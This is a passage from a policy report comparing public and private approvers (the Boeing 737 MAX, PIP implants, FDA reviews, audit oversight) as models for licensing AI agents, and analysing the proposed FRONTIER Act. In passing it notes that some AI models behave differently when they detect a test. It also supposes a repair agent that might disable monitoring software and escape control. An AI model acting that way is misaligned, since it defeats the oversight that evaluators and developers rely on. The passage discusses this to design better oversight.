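Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a company's unit, and Congress authorised more than $75 million for the FAA's own technical staff, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The act also bans putting undue pressure on unit members or giving them unrelated work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to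 Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The act repealed provisions that had directed the FAA to make full use of delegation, which Congress had passed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash.

The act also bars the FAA from delegating the certification of a "novel or unusual design feature" in critical components, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. That rule would cover a system like MCAS only if someone recognised it as novel, and Boeing had presented MCAS as an extension of an older function. The act did not entirely remove the pressure on employees either. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

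In an AI version of this arrangement, CAISI would authorise a developer's safety staff to approve that developer's agents. CAISI would get expert reviewers cheaply, but they would report problems with an agent to the company that wanted to use it.

### Europe's private device certifiers

In Europe, private organisations approve most medical devices that carry significant risk. National governments authorise these "notified bodies", and a manufacturer chooses and pays one from any EU country. For the riskiest devices, the notified body reviews the design and audits the manufacturer's quality system. Its certificate lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU. In the United States, the FDA's own staff review such devices, and high-risk ones usually need clinical trials.

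Under the European system, medical device manufacturers can shop for a lenient assessor, as bond issuers and car owners could. In 2012 reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company and an artificial hip with the same flaws as one already withdrawn, and found certifiers willing to help get the hip onto the market.

The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved design. Around 300,000 women in dozens of countries received PIP implants. A 2012 British government review found that they were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

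TÜV Rheinland, PIP's German notified body, audited the company repeatedly but missed the fraud. It usually announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone and the purchase records. It examined documents and procedures, and European rules did not require it to test the implants. Inspectors from the French regulator found the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures.

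The FDA, a public regulator, had already inspected the factory in 2000 because PIP also sold salt-water implants in the United States. It sent the company a warning letter listing manufacturing faults. The comparison is imperfect, because the FDA was examining a different product and arrived before PIP is thought to have started the large-scale fraud. The French regulator was also a public body, but its inspectors came to the factory only after years of complaints.

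The women found it hard to hold the certifier responsible. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though they had to act when they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. If the repair agent harmed someone, an auditor that had followed an agreed procedure could similarly argue that the procedure did not require it to look where the fault was.

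The EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which took effect in May 2021, introduced stricter monitoring of devices already in use (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*). It also requires notified bodies to visit factories unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Many notified bodies did not qualify under the new rules or did not apply. The rest could not keep up, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 because it feared hospitals would run short of devices. Private approvers can therefore also be slow when governments require them to be strict.

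### Comparing recalls

If private approval let more bad devices through, Europe should have had more recalls and safety alerts than the United States for comparable devices. Researchers have struggled to check this because European authorities kept much of the evidence from the public for years. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review published in 2012, found only one study that directly compared recalls in the EU and the United States. That study concluded that the two systems performed about equally well, but it was written by a consulting firm with funding from AdvaMed, the American device makers' association, and had not been peer reviewed.

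The review also covers a study by Heneghan and colleagues of 197 medical devices that companies withdrew or recalled in Britain between 2006 and 2010. They asked the makers of 192 of the devices which body had approved the device and on what clinical evidence, but only four makers provided the data. Without the names of the approving bodies, nobody could tell whether some bodies approved more faulty devices than others, so approving faulty devices could not damage a body's reputation.

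In 2016 Thomas Hwang and colleagues published a better comparison in the *British Medical Journal*, covering 309 heart, bone and brain devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 6.2.

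This result favours the public approver, but it does not isolate the effect of public approval. The FDA required evidence that a high-risk device helped patients, while the older European rules mainly required it to be safe and to perform as its maker intended. The outcomes might have differed less if both approvers had enforced the same standard. European patients also got many useful devices earlier.

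Recall counts alone can also mislead. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers 28,556 devices that the FDA let onto the market by one of two routes. The strict route requires clinical trials, while the easier one requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. Devices from the strict route had 2.7 times the recall hazard of the others, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The FDA sends the most dangerous devices down the strict route, so the gap probably reflects the devices themselves more than the quality of the review. Similarly, an institute that reviewed only the most powerful AI agents could have the worst accident record of any approver even if it were the most careful.

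Reporting of harm is uneven too. *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices*, a comparison of four jurisdictions, notes that most American reports come from manufacturers' representatives and that doctors have no duty to report. In Britain, the number of safety notices issued by manufacturers rose from 62 a year to 757 between 2006 and 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Manufacturers had probably started reporting more, since devices are unlikely to have become 12 times more dangerous in four years.

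### Public bodies with a second job

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the job of both licensing and promoting private nuclear reactors. The two roles soon conflicted, even though the commission did not depend on clients for its income. In 1965 a study for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the study, which became public only in 1973. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's engineers said they doubted the emergency cooling systems it had accepted.

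In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It gave licensing to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Five years later the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff and rules had come from the old commission, which may explain why the attitude persisted. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether the split made them less likely.

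The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, had a financial reason to favour the industry it policed. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties for the government and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees in one royalty office had taken gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with company staff.

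On 20 April 2010 BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. The Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator, had no rule requiring that test or explaining how to do it. BP submitted its plan for closing the well four days before the explosion, and the service approved it the same day. A presidential commission found that the service's concern for revenue had overshadowed safety, and that its staff lacked the training and resources to oversee drilling in deep water.

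In May 2010 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The service had both a conflict of interest and a shortage of skill, so the case cannot show which mattered more. Even an inspector with no conflict of interest might have approved BP's plan if they did not understand deepwater wells.

CAISI has a weaker version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, because it tests AI for a department that promotes American business. If the government took large stakes in AI companies or relied on them for tax revenue, its share of their profits could also create a conflict like the one oil royalties created. In both older cases, the government took many years to separate the conflicting jobs, and it did so for offshore drilling only after a disaster.

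### Drug approval and the pressure of time

The FDA's most famous refusal was a success for public approval. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Germany and Britain. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more evidence, which restarted the 60 days each time, while the company pressed her to approve the drug. By late 1961, when doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, it had harmed about 10,000 babies, very few of them American. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug works and get the FDA's approval before selling it.

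Reviews then grew longer. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained less about rejections than about how slowly the FDA approved good drugs. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters. The average review took 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

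The delay harmed patients in a way that is easy to overlook. Regulators are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because patients who die during a review rarely know that the drug exists. The Mercatus Center, an American think tank that generally favours less regulation, adds that strict or slow approval discourages companies from developing new drugs. An approver of AI agents would face the same imbalance of blame, at least for agents whose failures were visible. If it refused the repair agent and engineers went on checking good repairs, nobody would notice the wasted work.

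In 1992 Congress and the drug companies agreed to speed up reviews by having the companies pay fees. In return, the FDA would aim to act on 90% of applications by a deadline. The average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001. Company fees paid for 7% of the drug-review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025).

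These fees make the FDA less dependent on its clients than audit fees make an auditor. A company paid about $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data in the 2025 financial year, but it could not take that application to another reviewer. The FDA pools the money, and four fifths of its fee revenue target comes from annual charges on approved drugs. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency may spend the fees only if taxpayers also contribute a minimum amount, which was about $288 million that year.

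The industry as a whole has more influence than any one company. The fee law lasts five years, and the current one expires on 30 September 2027. If it lapsed, the FDA would lose more than three quarters of its money for reviewers. According to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, the FDA and the industry are already negotiating the next law, with patient groups and others also involved. The talks cover how quickly the FDA must decide, though the FDA says they exclude policy. BIO says the fees do not change any safety standard or force the FDA to take short cuts.

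In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that the FDA's review deadlines had made approvals less safe, finding that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff checked the data and found errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five severe warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed some too. In his corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

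These percentages represent only about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times, so reclassifying a few warnings could change the result considerably. The correction lowered the estimated risk for near-deadline drugs from nearly five times that of the others to three times.

In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues used a longer data series and first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. For important new drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell steeply after the deadline. There was no such peak before Congress introduced the deadlines. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later severe warning and 6.9 times the odds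 of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the rush shortens the final stage of review, when the FDA settles the label's warnings and the plans for managing a drug's risks.

Another possible explanation is that drugs with awkward safety questions take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for each drug's target disease, novelty and priority, but these may not capture how doubtful reviewers were. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that the 2012 analysis left out obvious factors of this kind and contained clear errors. With cleaned data, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so the critics were defending their own agency. Carpenter's data, however,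 had already needed correcting once. The deadlines clearly hurried decisions, but whether this harmed patients remains disputed.

Even if it did, the faster system may have been better overall. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the fee law had saved well over 100,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. They deliberately chose a high figure for the harm from withdrawn drugs, but they didn't count harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

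For an AI approver, what happens when it misses a deadline matters as much as how long the deadline is. Under the law in Kelsey's time, thalidomide would have been approved if she had done nothing. Today, if the FDA misses its target date, the drug stays off the market, though the agency's funding may suffer. If an approver of AI agents had 30 days to respond and silence counted as consent, a developer could get approval by submitting more requests than the staff could read.

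### Who paid, who decided and what failed

| Case | Who paid | Who decided | What failed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing paid the employees who did much of the checking | The FAA, relying on those employees | Warnings did not reach the FAA, and it kept the aircraft flying after the first crash | Well documented, but a single case |
| PIP implants | PIP | TÜV Rheinland, a private certifier | The certifier checked documents and not the implants | A single case, and a study of 309 devices also favours the US system |
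| Atomic Energy Commission | Taxpayers | The commission | It promoted the reactors that it licensed | Good on motive, weak on the effect on safety |
| Minerals Management Service | Taxpayers, while oil companies paid royalties to the government | The service | It lacked expertise, and revenue came before safety | Strong on both faults, but cannot separate them |
| FDA drug reviews | Mostly drug companies, through pooled fees | The FDA | Slow decisions before 1992, and possibly hasty ones since | Strong on speed, disputed on harm |

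Industry funding did not by itself determine how well an approver worked. Drug companies pay most of the cost of the FDA's reviews and PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, but only PIP could have chosen a different approver. This fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors became more accurate once factories could no longer choose them or control their pay. The FAA did not risk losing a client when it reviewed the 737 MAX, but it depended on Boeing for information. This dependence is a risk for any public institute that gets its evidence from the developer.

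These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't be used to compare how often public and private approvers fail. They are also mostly false approvals, since false refusals by either kind of approver leave less evidence.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators of drugs and aircraft have a fairly clear idea of what counts as failure. Researchers can count heart attacks in a drug trial, and investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed. There is still no agreed standard for failure by AI agents.

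A type certificate also covers a design that is expensive to change. Boeing needed years and a physical aircraft to put MCAS into service, while the company with the repair agent could extend its unsupervised work from four days to ten by editing a setting. Even an approver as fast as today's FDA would often finish judging an agent after its developer had replaced the model. The approver would have to approve limits within which the agent could change, rather than one fixed version.

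After staff at the breast-implant maker PIP deceived inspectors, the EU turned to surprise visits and random samples. These checks would be less reliable for AI agents because some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, which an implant cannot do. The approver would also need records of what the agent did in normal work, which only the company has.

The older approvers also had far more staff. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA's drug programme employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff and cost $1.76 billion. CAISI's annual budget is less than 1% of that. Based on their study of high-risk industries, Stein and colleagues estimated that public bodies might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. There are few frontier developers, so an AI approver would not need thousands of reviewers, but it would compete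 with those developers to hire each one.

Aircraft and medical devices usually need approval before they go to market, but the same rule for AI would miss agents that a developer uses in-house. Drug law is a better model because a company generally needs FDA clearance before it first tests a new drug on people in the United States. Testing then usually starts with a few dozen closely monitored volunteers and expands to thousands of patients if the results allow. An AI approver could similarly let the repair agent work alone for an hour, then a day, then four days, and check the logs before each extension.

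## Could government license private auditors to do the judging?

Checking an agent's logs before each increase in its autonomy would take many skilled reviewers, whom government institutes struggle to hire. Government could instead license private auditors, set the outcomes they must achieve and revoke the licences of those that fail. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire such an auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). IVOs would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, but an unfavourable judgement would not by itself restrict the developer. The closest precedent is the board that has overseen US financial auditors since the Enron scandal, and its inspections seem to have improved audits. Under the bill, though, developers would still choose and pay their auditors, and a political appointee would control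 the licences.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this idea "regulatory markets". They proposed it in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private organisations that can deliver the outcome and requires companies to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators set rules for their clients, monitor compliance, and compete on price and method. Government checks the results and can suspend or withdraw a licence.

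Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators know too little to write good technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. In the regulatory market they propose, elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists on private-sector salaries would work out how to stay within that limit. Clark's company would be a customer in this market, so he has a stake in how it works.

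Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators could compete by being lenient. They want government to guard against this by measuring results, which it can do for car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a careless auditor leaves its clients with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one leaves them with 0.2%. The careless auditor would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 98% for the careful one. Government would probably have no bad outcome to punish, so it would have to judge the auditors' methods, which is the work it wanted to hand over.

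### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited twice a year by CAISI-certified IVOs, and would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state laws, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

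The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The sponsors then split it up because a single bill might have had to go through eight committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which six lawmakers from both parties introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

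The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the licensing job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that most under secretaries need. The bill does not mention CAISI, so the government's own testers would have no guaranteed role in deciding which private testers qualify.

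The bill applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It sorts them by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years, counting affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
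| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check compliance with it, and report on the risks of in-house use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

A company has to exceed both amounts to reach a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of investors' money on a very powerful model but had little revenue would not need an IVO. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the act.

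### What an IVO would judge

An auditor under Illinois's new law will check whether a developer keeps its own promises, while an IVO would also judge whether those promises are good enough. The IVO would assess the developer's safety framework, management, risk monitoring and safeguards, and decide whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

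As in Illinois, a catastrophe must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model helping with certain weapons, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The act excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an IVO would not have to consider the Pentagon's lawful use of a model in an autonomous weapon.

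The standard is hard to apply. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 10% chance, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such chances precisely enough to tell these two cases apart with confidence. The act also does not specify whose benefits count or how to value them. A model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits would pass even at a 10% chance, so auditors could accept more danger from more lucrative products.

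Under the act, an IVO's assessments, reports and recommendations must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models as well as from their release. The repair agent would remain outside the scheme if it worked on a small online service, but if a very large developer let it repair the software that monitors its most powerful models, an IVO would have to consider whether the agent could disable the monitoring and escape control.

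The IVO would see much more than most outside evaluators do today. A developer would have to give it prompt access to unredacted records, systems and staff, with only narrow restrictions to protect the developer's secrets. OpenAI probably could not hold an IVO to its November terms for Apollo, which let OpenAI choose the employees Apollo may interview. The IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

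To get a licence, an organisation would submit its tests, methods, proposed subcontractors and staff qualifications. The under secretary would have to find every part of this plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The act requires rules on conflicts of interest, including reports on an IVO's funding sources and checks on its staff and leaders, but it leaves the details to the under secretary. For the annual compliance audit, the act bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer and any payment that depends on the result. It doesn't expressly ban either for IVOs, even though their judgments matter more.

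IVOs would take a while to start work. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. If the act became law in July 2027 and that licence came in March 2028, developers would have until March 2029 to hire one.

### What happens after a bad report

Suppose an IVO reports that the repair agent should not work on the monitoring software for four days without an engineer. The report goes to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over it in private after submission. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy,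 and send the IVO's opinion to the under secretary.

The developer does not have to stop the agent at any point in this process, so the agent could finish seven unsupervised four-day runs in those 30 days. A developer that withheld records or skipped the paperwork could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the act does not clearly penalise a developer for rejecting a recommendation. It tells the under secretary to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The under secretary could use these rules to make some recommendations compulsory, or could leave the recommendations as advice.

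Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praised the bill but wants Congress to strengthen this part by giving government more ways to make companies fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Emergency orders

If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order can apply to particular uses or require particular safeguards, so the secretary could let a developer keep the repair agent but require an engineer to approve each change. No American official has had such direct power to limit an agent's autonomy. The secretary could issue an order without a referral, and would not have to act on a referral.

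Section 8 of the act sets out a procedure that Howard Lutnick did not have to follow when he cut off Anthropic's models in June.

1. A provisional order can last up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
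3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it with a new finding, must publish it with redactions, and must send it to Congress within three days.
4. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, DC. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows it.

Developers that break an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break one could go to prison for up to ten years.

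This is a clear improvement on an unexplained letter. LawAI argues that using powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix soon. But a provisional order could keep a model off the market more than twice as long as the June block did, with almost no court review. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can overrule them. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final finding only if the department has published relevant methods, so a secretary who wants to act quickly has a reason not to publish any.

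The act would make Section 8 the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model for other reasons. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence users getting hold of the models, so the act probably would not have prevented the letter.

### Mandatory review by the NSA

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and a founding co-chair of the commission that rejected the June draft, wants government to do the judging itself. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before releasing them or deploying a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days,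 with one possible 30-day extension, to test whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

A developer could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. This would give the NSA the power to approve releases, which the FRONTIER Act would give to nobody. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review. He is probably right about clearances, since testers need to know how hostile states attack. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs hire specialist subcontractors, but it does not provide for sharing secrets with them.

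Gottheimer's proposal is weaker on autonomy. The NSA would examine what a model can do at release, but the company with the repair agent could later stop requiring an engineer's approval without changing the model. The review also appears not to cover models that a developer uses only in-house.

Critics of mandatory government review fear it would create a bottleneck. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies when the June draft came out, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Trump's executive order that week rejected compulsory preclearance. If six developers each released a model or substantial change every two months, the NSA would have about three reviews under way at any time, or six if it used every extension. That seems manageable for an agency of the NSA's size, unless its best testers were needed elsewhere.

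Gottheimer's bill limits the delay by allowing deployment if the government misses its deadline. An overloaded NSA would then approve models by default, as once happened with drugs under American law, and a developer would benefit from submitting its riskiest model when the agency was busiest.

Developers would not have to wait for an IVO, so a shortage of IVOs would lead to rushed or shallow assessments rather than the same queue. When Europe ran short of medical device certifiers, the EU postponed its deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a slow start would automatically delay the duty to hire an IVO, since that duty begins only after one has the capacity to accept the work.

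### Supporters, critics and the bill in December 2026

Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. Under the White House Accord, OpenAI and the other signatories accepted only outside assessors they chose themselves. Liccardo's remark does not show that any developer would welcome an assessor with a legal right to see its records. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

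The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded, wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, but the bill would exempt those in the lowest tier. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially. But it does not protect employees from dismissal or provide a way to report that a developer misled its IVO.

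State laws are the main obstacle to agreement. The bill's limit on state laws covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the limit's targets, so Illinois's compulsory audits could end before any IVO is licensed.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one and would require developers to report more incidents. Developers would also have to disclose recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people, and submit to audits of it. Of these changes, this one would bring the bill closest to judging autonomy, because the auditor would have to examine how much of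 the research people still control. Obernolte had not agreed to it.

In September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. Democrats will control both houses but without enough seats to override a veto, so any version will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

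### Enron and the accounting oversight board

Government already oversees private auditors in American finance. Companies that sell shares to the public must have a private firm audit their accounts. Until 2002 the accounting profession mostly policed itself, and large firms reviewed one another's work every three years. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, still had a clean report from its latest reviewer, Deloitte. The profession also funded its own overseer, the Public Oversight Board, and in 2000 refused to pay for a review of auditors' independence that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had requested.

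Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that advised its auditors on difficult questions, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, which ended its work for public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

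Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. The board registers auditors, writes standards for their work and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other firms with listed clients at least once every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board.

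The act also limited auditors' ties to clients. It banned most consulting for audit clients, required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate every five years, and had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor instead of the company's managers. But the company still chose and paid its own auditor. In 2011 the audit oversight board considered making companies change audit firms periodically. The House voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid this, and the board dropped the idea.

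| | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | NSA under Gottheimer's bill | Financial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the judge | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The law | A committee of the company's independent directors |
| Who pays | The developer | Presumably taxpayers | The company |
| What it judges | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | Dangerous capabilities | Whether the accounts are fair |
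| Use inside the company | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Apparently not | Does not apply |
| Effect of a bad finding | Publicity, and a referral if catastrophe is imminent | Generally blocks deployment until the developer follows the advice | The SEC generally does not accept the accounts |
| Who checks the judge | The under secretary | Not reported | The PCAOB, through regular inspections |

The last two rows show what the FRONTIER Act leaves out of the financial model. A company whose auditor rejects its accounts cannot meet its legal duty to file them, so the auditor's opinion matters even to managers who do not care about publicity. An IVO's opinion would have no such effect. The under secretary could read an IVO's files on request and order a new assessment to check the IVO's findings, but the act does not require regular inspections.

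### Did the inspections improve audits?

There is fairly good evidence that the board's inspections improved audits. Some governments did not let the board inspect audit firms in their countries, so in a 2016 study Phillip Lamoreaux compared two groups of foreign auditors of US-listed companies, those the board could inspect and those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began. The study is strong evidence but not proof, because countries that refused access may have differed from the others in ways that changed over the same years.

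Investors also seem to have trusted company accounts more after the board began inspections. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices then responded more strongly to unexpected profits. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 act. Those that left had been worse on average than those that stayed, and the auditors that replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive. Stricter oversight therefore reduced the number of auditors and raised their average quality.

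Inspections have not made all audits good. The board's inspectors found that auditors had not collected enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so these figures are higher than the overall failure rate, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The board also has to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare firms.

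Inspected firms can also cheat. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the board who helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. An IVO that knew which test logs the under secretary would check could cheat in a similar way.

Evidence from financial auditing probably makes AI auditing look more promising than it is. An inspector can compare a financial auditor's work with invoices, bank records and detailed standards, and some mistakes come to light when companies fail or correct their accounts. AI auditors have no agreed standard for judging when an agent can safely work alone, and a mistaken approval may never be discovered. The main lesson that carries over is that someone outside the auditing profession should regularly read the auditors' files.

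### Fees, competition and the threat to a licence

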